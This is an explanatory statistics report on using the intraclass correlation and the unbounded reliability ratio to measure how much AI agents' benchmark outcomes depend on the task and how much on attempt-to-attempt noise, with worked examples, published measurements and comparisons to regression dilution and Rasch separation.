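# Intraclass correlation and the reliability ratio: how far outcomes depend on the task and how far on attempt-to-attempt noise

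## Tasks, attempts and the two sources of variation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) and the reliability ratio are statistics that compare how much the measured things differ from one another with how much repeated measurements of the same thing differ. Psychologists and medical researchers have used the ICC for decades to judge how much they can trust a rating or a test. Since late 2025 it has also appeared in evaluations of AI agents, where the measured things are usually tasks and the repeated measurements are repeated attempts at each task.

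An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, such as repairing bugs in real software. A grader checks whether the agent succeeded at each task. The headline figure is nearly always accuracy, the percentage of tasks the agent passes, and it often comes from a single attempt at each task. But an agent that repairs a bug on one attempt may fail on the next, even if neither the agent nor the bug has changed. A benchmark result therefore reflects both which tasks the agent can do and chance variation between attempts.

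### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents take a benchmark of ten tasks. The steady agent always passes tasks 1 to 5 and always fails tasks 6 to 10. The coin-flip agent passes each task half the time, at random. Both have an accuracy of 50%.

If each agent runs through the benchmark once, the steady agent passes five tasks. About one time in four, the coin-flip agent also passes exactly five, and the two results look the same. Averaging over more runs does not distinguish the agents, because both averages settle at 50%.

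This difference matters greatly to users. A user who needs task 3 done can rely on the steady agent, but one who needs task 8 done should use something else. The coin-flip agent is unpredictable on both tasks, though trying again helps. On any task, the chance that at least one of its five attempts succeeds is about 97%, and the chance that all five succeed is about 3%. For the steady agent, both chances average 50% over the ten tasks. Telling the two agents apart requires at least two attempts at each task, with the outcomes recorded separately for each task. Across two attempts, the steady agent's outcomes match on every task, while the coin-flip agent's differ on about five of the ten.

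Real agents fall somewhere between the two, and some come close to the steady one. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. In one of the test's two input-output modes, it earned full credit on 40 tasks in all five runs, on five tasks in no runs, and on the other five in only some runs. *AgentLens* (2026) found more variation, partly because it used a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, chosen to expose it. Of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall quality index varied little between runs, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94, so a stable total is poor evidence that an agent performs consistently on each task.

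### Score, task effect and noise

A *task* is one item of a benchmark, and a benchmark has n tasks. An *attempt* is one independent run of an agent on one task, and each task gets k attempts. Many authors call an attempt a "run" or "trial", but "run" can also mean one pass through the whole benchmark, which this report calls a "full run". The *task success rate*, p_i, is the probability that the agent passes task i on one attempt. It can't be observed directly, only estimated from attempts. Seven passes in ten attempts suggest a rate of 0.7, but an agent with a true rate of 0.5 passes at least seven out of ten about one time in six. *Accuracy*, μ, is the average of the task success rates over all tasks, and a full run gives an estimate of it.

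*Variance* measures spread as the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, every score for either invented agent is 0.5 from the mean of 0.5, so the variance of all the scores is 0.25 for both. The agents differ only in how much of that variance is between tasks and how much is between attempts at the same task.

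A simple model makes that precise:

score = overall mean + task effect + attempt noise

*Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) uses the same model for ratings made by people. Each rating is the sum of an overall mean, the distance of the target's "true score" from that mean, and a residual. For an agent, the task effect is its success rate on the task minus its accuracy, and attempt noise is whatever remains. If an agent has an accuracy of 0.6 and passes a task 90% of the time, the task effect is +0.3. An attempt that passes scores 1, which is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1, so its noise is +0.1. An attempt that fails scores 0, so its noise is −0.9. Over nine passes and one fail, the noise sums to zero, because the task effect already contains everything about the task that persists from attempt to attempt.

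This cancelling is also why the variance splits into two parts. An attempt's distance from the overall mean is its task effect plus its noise. Squaring that sum gives the squared task effect, plus the squared noise, plus twice their product. On any one task, the task effect is constant and the noise averages zero, so the product averages zero too. The total variance is therefore the *between-task variance* (σ_B²), which is the spread of the task success rates, plus the *within-task variance* (σ_W²), which is the spread of attempts around their own task's rate, averaged over tasks.

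| | Steady agent | Coin-flip agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task success rates | five at 1, five at 0 | ten at 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Between-task variance | 0.25 | 0 |
| Within-task variance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) splits the variation in outcomes for Anthropic's Sonnet, on 87 tasks with five repeats, into 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. Most of the variation lay between tasks, but of the 24 tasks that Sonnet passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time.

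The task effect measures how difficult a task is for a particular agent. The steady agent and the coin-flip agent attempted the same ten tasks, but only one of them has any between-task variance. Noise depends on the agent too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports that, over 50 tasks run under identical conditions, results varied on 18% of tasks for the most stable model and 46% for the least stable. Noise can also differ between tasks. Shrout and Fleiss assume normally distributed noise with the same variance for every target, but pass-or-fail scores break that assumption, since they vary far less on a task the agent passes 99% of the time than on one it passes 50% of the time. The variance can still be split into between-task and within-task parts, because the split requires only that the noise average zero, but the within-task variance is then an average over tasks that may have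 very different amounts of noise.

### Where attempt noise comes from

The most familiar source is the language model itself. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. In a chat, a different draw may only change the wording. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that in an agent, a different token can lead to a different search query or code edit, and so to a different result for the model to read before it takes its next step.

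Hydari and Iqbal group the remaining sources of variation by the layer where they arise. The servers that run the model can return slightly different probabilities for the same input. The agent's software may retrieve different documents, assemble the prompt differently, fail to parse an answer, retry, or reach a time limit. Outside the system, a web page or database row may change, or a web service may not respond.

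Computing infrastructure is an often neglected source of variation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that up to 6% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, were failing because of errors in the containers that hosted them, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The system killed any container that exceeded its memory allowance, even for a moment. When the engineers lifted the limits, these errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the overall success rate rose by 6 percentage points. A brief memory spike that kills one attempt but not the next is attempt noise, but the 6-point gap is a lasting difference between two setups, so repeating attempts under the strict setup would not average it out. The engineers also suspected, but did not formally test, that pass rates drift with the time of day, probably because the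 model responds more slowly under heavy traffic. If so, attempts from the same hour are not fully independent, and back-to-back repeats will understate the noise. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since given every task in version 4.0 an eight-hour time limit and repaired 19 tasks for flakiness or unclear specification.

The grader can also add noise. Automated tests mostly return the same verdict on the same work, but many benchmarks use a second language model as the judge, and its verdicts can vary between runs. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on one set of conversations, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested judges that compare pairs of fixed answers and found that a majority vote needed 11 repeats on average to match the verdict of 50 repeats with 95% probability. With only one score per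 attempt, an evaluator cannot separate the judge's noise from the agent's.

An experiment can sometimes separate noise in the agent's work from noise in the scoring. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Re-running a program that an agent had delivered changed its score by about 0.0002. The standard deviation between identical runs of a typical pairing was 0.0107, about fifty times as large, so almost all of the noise on this task came from the agent and the services behind it.

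### Why temperature zero does not remove it

Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly each token is drawn. An agent's behavior still varies between attempts at temperature 0, even though the software then always takes the most probable token and the agent should in theory do the same thing every time. Random token draws are also not the only source of variation. For example, a web page can change overnight, which affects an agent at any temperature.

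Even the model's own output varies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to computer arithmetic combined with shared servers. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds the numbers for each request. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user controls. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can decide which one ranks higher. Hardware and numerical precision have similar effects, which *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) examines across 12 runtime configurations.

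*WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web development, ran the same coding model at temperature 0 in two configurations that differed only in a simulated user who stepped in after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore have matched, but on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) one passed and the other failed. The same comparison with a different coding model gave 12.7%.

### How far single-run scores move

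The largest direct measurement is in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026). They combined three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with each of two scaffolds, the surrounding software that turns a model into an agent. They tested each of the six combinations at its recommended temperature and at 0. Each of the resulting twelve configurations ran ten times through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, for 60,000 attempts in all.

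Within each configuration, the best of the ten full runs scored between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. For example, DeepSWE-preview on the simpler scaffold averaged 31.4%, with single runs ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%. Every run used the same 500 tasks, so differences between tasks cannot have contributed to this spread. The spread is the attempt noise that remains after averaging over the 500 tasks.

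The range is the gap between the best and worst of ten runs, which is wider than the expected gap between two, so the standard deviations are a better guide. They go from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, two full runs of the same agent differ by about 1.7 points on average. That is still enough to support the paper's warning that a reported gain of two or three points, based on one run each, may be noise.

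These figures also place the agents between the two invented ones. On 500 tasks, a steady agent would have a standard deviation of 0, and a coin-flip agent one of about 2.2 points. The task-level results show the same pattern. DeepSWE-preview on the richer scaffold had an accuracy of 34.4%, with a 52.9% chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts and a 15.5% chance of solving it all five times. Both chances would be 34.4% for an agent with the same accuracy but no attempt noise. For an agent with a 34.4% chance of success on every task, they would be about 88% and 0.5%.

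Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation. The standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six combinations and rose in the other four, although ten runs are too few to take the increases very seriously. The setting did make runs diverge later. For DeepSWE-preview on the simpler scaffold, the typical first difference between two runs moved from token 5 to token 56. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how a component of the web framework Django handles pages. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". As a result, their first tool calls differed, with one searching a single assumed file and the other a whole directory. The run that searched the single file patched the wrong place and failed, while the other run passed.

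It is less certain how far the numbers apply to other agents. They come from one benchmark, where the models solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks. The GPT-6 Astra results above suggest that a strong agent's results can vary much less between attempts when the tasks are well within its ability.

### From brothers to agents

The idea of comparing these two kinds of variation is about a century old. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, Fisher (1925) explained the intraclass correlation (ICC) using measurements of pairs of brothers. When it does not matter which brother is older, one can treat both as members of a single class and ask how closely brothers resemble each other compared with people in general. Fisher argued that the correlation measures "the relative importance of two groups of factors causing variation", those that brothers share and those that they do not. Attempts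 at one task are like brothers in one family, because their order does not matter. Later researchers used the ICC to measure how reliable ratings are, in numerous versions that can give quite different results on the same data. Shrout and Fleiss (1979) published guidelines for choosing among six of these versions when k judges rate n targets. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) proposed the ICC for AI agents, with tasks in place of targets and attempts in place of judges, and tried it on the question sets GAIA and FRAMES. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) adapts it to set aside shifts common to a whole run, such as those caused by slow servers, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies it to differences between agent configurations on a single task.

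## The two definitions, and why one is bounded and the other is not

Both measures combine the same two variances. The intraclass correlation, ρ, divides the between-task variance by the total variance:

ρ = σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_W²)

The reliability ratio, λ, divides it by the within-task variance alone:

λ = σ_B² / σ_W²

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports a between-task variance of 0.143 and a noise variance of 0.040 for Sonnet. The ICC is therefore 0.143 / (0.143 + 0.040), or 0.78, and the reliability ratio is 0.143 / 0.040, or about 3.6. So 78% of the total variance lies between tasks or, equivalently, the between-task variance is about 3.6 times the noise variance. The coin-flip agent scores 0 on both measures. The steady agent has an ICC of 1, but its reliability ratio is undefined because its noise variance is zero.

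Neither measure depends on the units of the score. Marking tasks out of 100 instead of out of 1 multiplies both variances by 10,000 and leaves both measures unchanged. Doubling σ_B² also has the same effect on λ, and so on ρ, as halving σ_W², so a high value alone isn't enough to tell whether it comes from a consistent agent or from a benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty.

Shrout and Fleiss described six versions of the ICC and labeled this one ICC(1,1). The first 1 stands for the one-way model, in which attempts share only their task. The second 1 means that the figure describes a single score, not an average of several (averaging k attempts multiplies λ by k). Mustahsan and colleagues chose this version for agents and treat a benchmark's tasks as a sample from a larger population of possible tasks.

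### The ICC as the correlation between two attempts

Statisticians call ρ a correlation, although it is defined as a share of variance. Suppose an agent goes through a benchmark twice, and an evaluator records the scores in two columns, one for each run, with a row for each task. The correlation between the columns is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations.

Let a be the task effect and e₁ and e₂ the noise in the two attempts. The two scores then differ from the overall mean by a + e₁ and a + e₂. Their covariance is the average of the product

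(a + e₁)(a + e₂) = a² + a·e₂ + a·e₁ + e₁·e₂

The average of a² over tasks is the between-task variance, σ_B². The two middle terms average zero because the noise averages zero on every task. If the attempts are independent, the last term also averages zero, so the covariance is σ_B². Each column has variance σ_B² + σ_W², so the product of the two standard deviations is also σ_B² + σ_W², and the correlation is σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_W²), which is ρ.

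*Reliability* (Revelle and Condon, 2014) traces the result to the psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 he considered two tests that measure the same true scores with independent errors of equal size. The correlation between the two tests equals the share of each test's variance that comes from the true scores.

Suppose an agent is scored pass or fail, and it passes half the tasks of a benchmark 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.6. Each task's success rate differs from that by 0.3, so the between-task variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The within-task variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on the easier tasks and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the harder ones, an average of 0.15. The ICC is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.15) = 0.375, and the reliability ratio is 0.09 / 0.15 = 0.6.

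If the agent tries a randomly chosen task twice, both attempts pass with probability (0.81 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.45. The second attempt passes with probability 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75 if the first passed, and 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375 if the first failed. The difference is 0.375, which equals the ICC. For pass-or-fail scores, ρ always equals the chance of passing a task after an earlier pass minus the chance after an earlier failure. That difference is 1 for the steady agent, which always repeats its earlier result, and 0 for the coin-flip agent, whose earlier result doesn't affect its chance of passing.

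The derivation assumes that attempts are independent. If back-to-back attempts share some of their noise, e₁·e₂ averages more than zero and the correlation comes out too high. A disturbance that affects one full run makes it too low, because it shifts one attempt at every task and the one-way model treats that shift as noise. *Measured or Real?* (2026), which examines measurements derived from AI models, uses the one-way ICC where repeats are interchangeable. It reports the reliability of a score using a two-way analysis, which separates such shared shifts from the noise.

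### Why the ICC stops at 1

The denominator of ρ is the numerator, σ_B², plus a noise term that cannot be negative, so ρ cannot exceed 1. It equals 1 only if there is no noise.

The ratio λ is unbounded because its denominator, the within-task variance, does not include the between-task variance and can be arbitrarily small. If the between-task variance is 0.20 and the within-task variance is 0.02, the ICC is 0.909 and λ is 10. Reducing the within-task variance to 0.01 raises them to 0.952 and 20, and reducing it to 0.001 raises them to 0.995 and 200. The ICC approaches its maximum of 1, while λ grows in inverse proportion to the within-task variance and is infinite when that variance is zero.

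Both measures have a floor of 0, which they reach when every task has the same success rate and only noise is left. (An estimate from a few attempts can fall below 0, even though the true value can't.)

If both variances are zero, both formulas become 0/0 and both measures are undefined. This happens when an agent passes every task on every attempt or fails every task on every attempt. Such an agent is perfectly consistent, but its ICC is not 1 because there is no variance to divide up. An evaluator who gets this result on an easy benchmark should report it as undefined and leave it out of any average, because a 0 or a 1 would be made up.

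### Converting one into the other

The share of variance that is noise is 1 − ρ = σ_W² / (σ_B² + σ_W²). Dividing ρ by this share cancels the total variance and leaves σ_B² / σ_W², so

λ = ρ / (1 − ρ)

Multiplying out gives λ − λρ = ρ, and solving for ρ gives

ρ = λ / (1 + λ)

An ICC converts to the ratio in the same way that a probability converts to odds. An ICC of 0.75 is a ratio of 3, just as a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1.

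The slope of λ with respect to ρ is 1/(1 − ρ)², so the ratio rises much faster than the ICC when the ICC is close to 1.

| ICC (ρ) | Reliability ratio (λ) | Slope 1/(1 − ρ)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 16 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 400 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 10,000 |

The ratio is more sensitive to changes in the ICC when the ICC is high. An increase of 0.01 in the ICC adds about 0.04 to the ratio when the ICC is near 0.50, and 4 or 5 when it is near 0.95. When the ICC rises from 0.95 to 0.99, noise falls from 5% of the variance to 1%, and the ratio rises from 19 to 99.

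Whether the stretching helps depends on how precisely the ICC is known. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend collecting enough data to estimate an ICC to within about 0.06. For an estimate of 0.65, that margin allows a reliability ratio between 1.4 and 2.4. For an estimate of 0.90, which gives a ratio of 9, it allows one between 5 and 24.

The conversion also makes it easy to check published figures. In a calculation about how to allocate a fixed number of attempts, Mustahsan and colleagues describe variance ratios of about 5 as typical. A ratio of 5 means an ICC of 0.83, which is higher than any ICC they report. Their ICCs run from 0.304 to 0.774, equivalent to ratios of 0.44 to 3.4. The error has little effect, since a ratio of 2 gives nearly the same result, but it would be hard to notice without converting between the two measures.

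They also borrow verbal labels from medical research, where an ICC below 0.50 counts as poor, 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate and anything above that as good. These boundaries correspond to ratios of 1 and 3. The boundary at 1 has a natural meaning, because the differences between tasks and the noise are equally large there, while the boundary at 3 is a convention.

### The same order on one benchmark, a different order on average

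A larger ICC always means a larger reliability ratio, because the slope is positive everywhere. The two measures therefore rank any set of models identically on a single benchmark.

That guarantee no longer holds for averages over several benchmarks. Suppose model A has ICCs of 0.50 and 0.95 on two benchmarks, and model B has 0.80 on both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ICCs | 0.50 and 0.95 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
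| Reliability ratios | 1 and 19 | 4 and 4 |
| Mean ICC | 0.725 | 0.80 |
| Mean ratio | 10 | 4 |
| Mean of 1/λ | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Mean of ln λ | 1.47 | 1.39 |

Model B has the higher mean ICC, but model A has a much higher mean ratio. Model A's two ratios sum to 20, and its second benchmark contributes 19 of that, so its poor result on the first barely affects the mean. On the ICC scale, model A is only 0.15 above model B on the second benchmark and 0.30 below on the first.

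Published results contain at least one such reversal. Mustahsan and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 50 questions each from GAIA and FRAMES, with 64 attempts per question. Qwen's ICCs were 0.736 on GAIA and 0.617 on FRAMES, and DeepSeek's were 0.699 and 0.663. DeepSeek has the higher mean ICC (0.681 against 0.677), but Qwen has the higher mean ratio (2.20 against 2.14). These differences are far too small to establish that either model is more consistent, so a ranking based on them would reflect only the choice of scale.

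Another defect of the arithmetic mean of the ratio is that it can favor a different model depending on whether we divide the between-task variance by the noise or the noise by the between-task variance. Nothing in the data determines which to use. If we divide the noise by the between-task variance, a lower figure is better, and model B wins with 0.25 against 0.53.

Taking logarithms removes this problem. Since ln λ = ln σ_B² − ln σ_W², turning the fraction over only changes the sign. Halving the noise variance adds 0.69 to ln λ whether the ICC starts at 0.30 or at 0.95. The scale is also symmetric about an ICC of 0.50, where ln λ is 0, so 0.90 lies as far above the midpoint (+2.20) as 0.10 lies below it (−2.20). Plotting λ on a logarithmic axis separates models with ICCs of 0.95 and 0.99, which almost touch on a chart of ICCs, and stops one model with a λ of 99 from squeezing the others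 together, as it would on a linear axis.

Models A and B have nearly equal average log ratios, which convert back to ratios of 4.4 and 4, or ICCs of 0.81 and 0.80. That seems a fair summary, because model A's ratio is a quarter of model B's on one benchmark and nearly five times model B's on the other. DeepSeek stays very slightly ahead of Qwen.

Averaging ICCs directly can still be reasonable. If every benchmark has the same total variance, the mean ICC is exactly the share of the combined variance that lies between tasks, so it suits anyone who wants to know that share. The logarithm is also infinite when the ICC is exactly 0 or 1, and an estimate close to either end can dominate the average. For two or three benchmarks, it is better to print every value than to average them.

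Computing one ICC on the pooled tasks of several benchmarks is not equivalent to averaging the benchmarks' separate ICCs, because pooling counts differences between benchmarks as differences between tasks. Suppose an agent passes every task of one benchmark 20% of the time and every task of another, equally large, 80% of the time. The ICC is 0 on each. For the combined set, the between-task variance is 0.09 and the within-task variance is 0.16, so the ICC is 0.36. That value is correct for the combined set but very misleading about the individual benchmarks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* gives a corresponding warning for ICCs that compare agent configurations, where pooling raw scores from several tasks would raise the ICC above its value on every single task.

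### What other authors mean by "reliability ratio"

Statisticians already used the name "reliability ratio" for the bounded measure. They use it in regression, where an analyst estimates how much an outcome changes when a risk factor rises by one unit. Random error in measuring the risk factor makes the estimated slope too shallow. *Regression dilution bias* defines the reliability ratio as the variance of people's usual values divided by the variance of their observed values, which includes the error. The ratio therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the observed slope is the true slope multiplied by this ratio. *Reflection on modern methods* derives the same factor, writes it as ρ and identifies it as the ICC.

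Confusing the two definitions produces wrong answers. Suppose the true slope is 2 and the reliability ratio used in regression is 0.6, so the analyst observes a slope of 1.2. Dividing 1.2 by 0.6 recovers the true slope. The unbounded ratio for the same data is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and dividing 1.2 by 1.5 gives 0.8, which is further from the true slope than the uncorrected estimate.

The symbol λ does not show which definition a paper is using. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (2024), a study of teachers' evaluations and pupils' socioeconomic status, uses λ for the bounded reliability ratio and divides a regression coefficient by it. One of its formulas contains (1 − λ)/λ, which is noise divided by signal and thus the reciprocal of the unbounded λ. In genetics, *Design and model choices shape inference of age-varying genetic effects* uses λ for a "dilution ratio" between 0 and 1, the total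 variance minus the error variance, divided by the total. A reader can tell which definition a paper uses by checking whether the denominator includes the numerator.

Even the upper limit of 1 depends on an assumption about how the errors relate to the true values. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025), which compares survey answers with administrative records, notes that researchers have extended the reliability ratio to errors that are correlated with the truth. For example, high earners might understate their income and low earners overstate it. The formula then includes covariances, and the ratio can exceed 1 if the covariance between the errors and the true values is negative enough. Attempt noise cannot push the ratio above 1, because it averages zero on every task by definition and is therefore uncorrelated with the task effect.

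Loose use of the word "ratio" causes confusion in writing about agents too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* describes a between-task part and a within-task part of the variance and then introduces "their ratio", but its formula is for the ICC, and the 0.78 it reports for Sonnet is an ICC. A reader who took "their ratio" literally would conclude that Sonnet's noise is larger than the differences between tasks, when it is less than a third as large. Health researchers also use "ratio" this way. *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* describes a family of "variance ratio" methods, all of which estimate the share of total variance that lies between providers.

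### Signal-to-noise ratios

The usual name for the unbounded quantity in test theory is the signal-to-noise ratio. Revelle and Condon write it as ρ²/(1 − ρ²) and credit the expression to Cronbach and Gleser (1964) and Brennan and Kane (1977). Their ρ is the correlation between a person's true score and observed score, so ρ² is the reliability. In the notation for agents, ρ² is the ICC and the signal-to-noise ratio is λ.

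What counts as signal depends on the purpose of the measurement. For tests of how much of a subject a person has mastered, Brennan and Kane (1977) developed three signal-to-noise ratios, one for each kind of decision the test might inform. The three ratios have the same noise but different signals, so a signal-to-noise ratio is hard to interpret unless its author defines the signal.

*Replicate Me if You Can*, a study of individual differences in reading, divides the standard deviation between people by the standard deviation between trials. This is the square root of a variance ratio, so a value of 0.1 corresponds to a λ of 0.01. A reader who mistook that 0.1 for λ would overstate the signal by a factor of ten.

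*Signal and Noise* (2025) applies the term to language-model benchmarks, but its signal comes from differences between models. It defines signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the mean score. If the weakest model scores 40%, the strongest 60% and the average is 50%, the signal is 0.4. The signal-to-noise ratio helps to identify benchmarks on which decisions made with small models also hold for large ones. Neither signal nor noise alone does this well. The ratio cannot be converted into any one agent's λ, because it does not include differences between tasks.

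### The separation index

The closest relative of the reliability ratio comes from Rasch measurement, a branch of educational testing that places people's abilities and the difficulty of test items on a single scale. Its practitioners report a separation index, G, which is the standard deviation of the true measures divided by the typical error in a measure. Wright (1996), in *Reliability and Separation*, gives the motive directly: since reliability can only go from 0 to 1, it is convenient to express it on a scale from 0 to infinity. The formula is

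G = √(R / (1 − R))

where R is the reliability. G is therefore the square root of the signal-to-noise ratio for the same measures, and G² corresponds to λ. The square root puts it in the units of the measures themselves, so a G of 3 means that people's abilities spread out three times as widely as the errors.

A table in William Fisher's *Reliability, Separation, Strata Statistics* (1992) shows the same compression that affects the ICC. As G goes from 4 to 7, reliability rises only from 0.94 to 0.98, while the number of ability levels the test can distinguish rises from five to nine.

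To count those levels, Fisher starts with a range of four true standard deviations, which covers nearly all the true measures. He adds one error to that range because observed measures spread more widely than true ones. He counts two levels as distinct if they are three errors apart, so dividing the range by that spacing gives (4G + 1)/3 levels. The three is rounded up from the threshold for a significant difference. *Number of Person or Item Strata* explains that two measures differ significantly at the 5% level if they are 1.96 × √2, or about 2.77, errors apart. Wright is more cautious and takes G itself as the number of levels. A test with a reliability of 0.8 has a G of 2, so it has two levels by his count and three by Fisher's.

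Separation shares a weakness with reliability. *Interpreting Reliabilities* calls reliability "a cryptic index" because it merges the spread of the people tested with the precision of the test, which a user would like to know separately. Its example is a test with a reliability of 0.88 and a separation of 2.7. G and λ also merge spread with precision. A test has a higher G in a school with pupils of all abilities than in a selective one, even if it measures each pupil equally well. Similarly, an agent has a higher λ on a benchmark that mixes trivial tasks with impossible ones than on one whose tasks are similar in difficulty.

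The count of levels applies only partly to agents, because it assumes that a measure can take many values and that its errors are of similar size throughout. An average over many attempts at a task meets these assumptions reasonably well, except where the success rate is near 0 or 1. A single pass-or-fail attempt does not, because it can sort the tasks into only two groups, however large λ is.

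## Pass-or-fail scoring: how accuracy limits both measures

When every score is 0 or 1, accuracy determines the total variance. An agent that passes 73% of its attempts has a total variance of 0.197, however its successes are spread across tasks, and the ICC is the share of that variance that lies between tasks. Accuracy and the ICC together therefore determine the attempt noise and how often two attempts at the same task have different outcomes.

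### Why the two variances add up to μ(1 − μ)

The variance of a set of numbers equals the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Pass-or-fail scores are all 0 or 1, and squaring leaves them unchanged, so the average of their squares is also μ. The total variance is therefore μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ).

The same reasoning applies to a single task. Attempts at task i have a variance of p_i − p_i², and averaging this over the tasks gives

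σ_W² = μ − (average of p_i²)

The between-task variance is the variance of the success rates themselves:

σ_B² = (average of p_i²) − μ²

Adding the two lines cancels the average of p_i² and leaves

σ_B² + σ_W² = μ(1 − μ)

Accuracy alone gives the denominator of the ICC, so

ρ = Var(p_i) / [μ(1 − μ)]

σ_W² = μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ)

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses the first of these formulas for language models that answer the same question many times.

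The identity can also be used to check published variances. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its runs under the more detailed of two prompts, so its total variance should be 0.2408. The paper reports a variance of 0.1883 between problems and 0.0545 within them, which add up to 0.2428. The sum is slightly too high because the paper's formula for the variance between problems divides by 98 instead of 99.

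The total is largest at 50% accuracy, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%. Neither variance can exceed the total. On a large benchmark, the ICC can still take any value from 0 to 1 at any accuracy except 0% or 100%, because the same accuracy can come from tasks that all have the same success rate, from a mix of tasks that always pass and tasks that always fail, or from anything in between.

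### Disagreement rate and pass^2

Two attempts at task i end differently if the first passes and the second fails, or the reverse. The probability is 2p_i(1 − p_i), and its average over tasks is twice the within-task variance:

disagreement rate = 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ)

Both attempts pass with probability p_i². The average of p_i² is σ_B² + μ², so

pass^2 = μ² + ρμ(1 − μ)

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, rearranges this relation to calculate the correlation between two runs from accuracy and pass^2 at a given task length. The same calculation applied to a whole benchmark gives the ICC, so readers can calculate the ICC whenever accuracy and pass^2 are both published.

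Take two agents with an accuracy of 73%, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with an ICC of 0.30.

| | ICC 0.66 | ICC 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability ratio | 1.94 | 0.43 |
| Between-task variance | 0.130 | 0.059 |
| Within-task variance | 0.067 | 0.138 |
| Both attempts pass (pass^2) | 66% | 59% |
| Both attempts fail | 20% | 13% |
| Attempts disagree | 13% | 28% |
| Second attempt passes after a pass | 91% | 81% |
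| Second attempt passes after a failure | 25% | 51% |

The agents differ by 14 points in disagreement but by 7 in pass^2, because pass^2 equals accuracy minus half the disagreement rate. The last row matters most to a user whose first attempt has failed. A second attempt succeeds about half the time with the noisier agent and a quarter of the time with the steadier one, which fails mostly on tasks it cannot do.

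Rearranging the disagreement formula gives

ρ = 1 − (disagreement rate) / [2μ(1 − μ)]

The denominator is the highest disagreement rate possible at the agent's accuracy, which occurs when every task has the same success rate. Because this maximum depends on accuracy, the ICC can rank agents differently from the disagreement rate. Suppose one agent has 95% accuracy and its attempts disagree 5% of the time, while another has 60% accuracy and its attempts disagree 12% of the time. The first agent's maximum is 9.5%, so its ICC is 0.47. The second agent's maximum is 48%, so its ICC is 0.75. A user who wants the same outcome every time should prefer the first agent, despite its lower ICC.

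### The beta-binomial model

Accuracy and the ICC together determine the probability of each result over two attempts, but not over three or more. The previous section's example agent, which passes half its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, has an accuracy of 0.6 and an ICC of 0.375. Another agent could have the same accuracy and ICC if it always passed 22.5% of its tasks, never passed 15%, and passed each of the remaining 62.5% on 60% of attempts. Both agents have a pass^2 of 45%, but pass^10 is 17% for the first and 23% for the second.

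To go beyond two attempts, an analyst has to assume something about how the success rates spread out. The usual choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, α and β. In the beta-binomial model, each task's success rate is a random draw from this distribution, and the attempts at the task are then independent with that rate. The mean is μ = α/(α + β), and the variance is μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1). Dividing the variance by μ(1 − μ) gives

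ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

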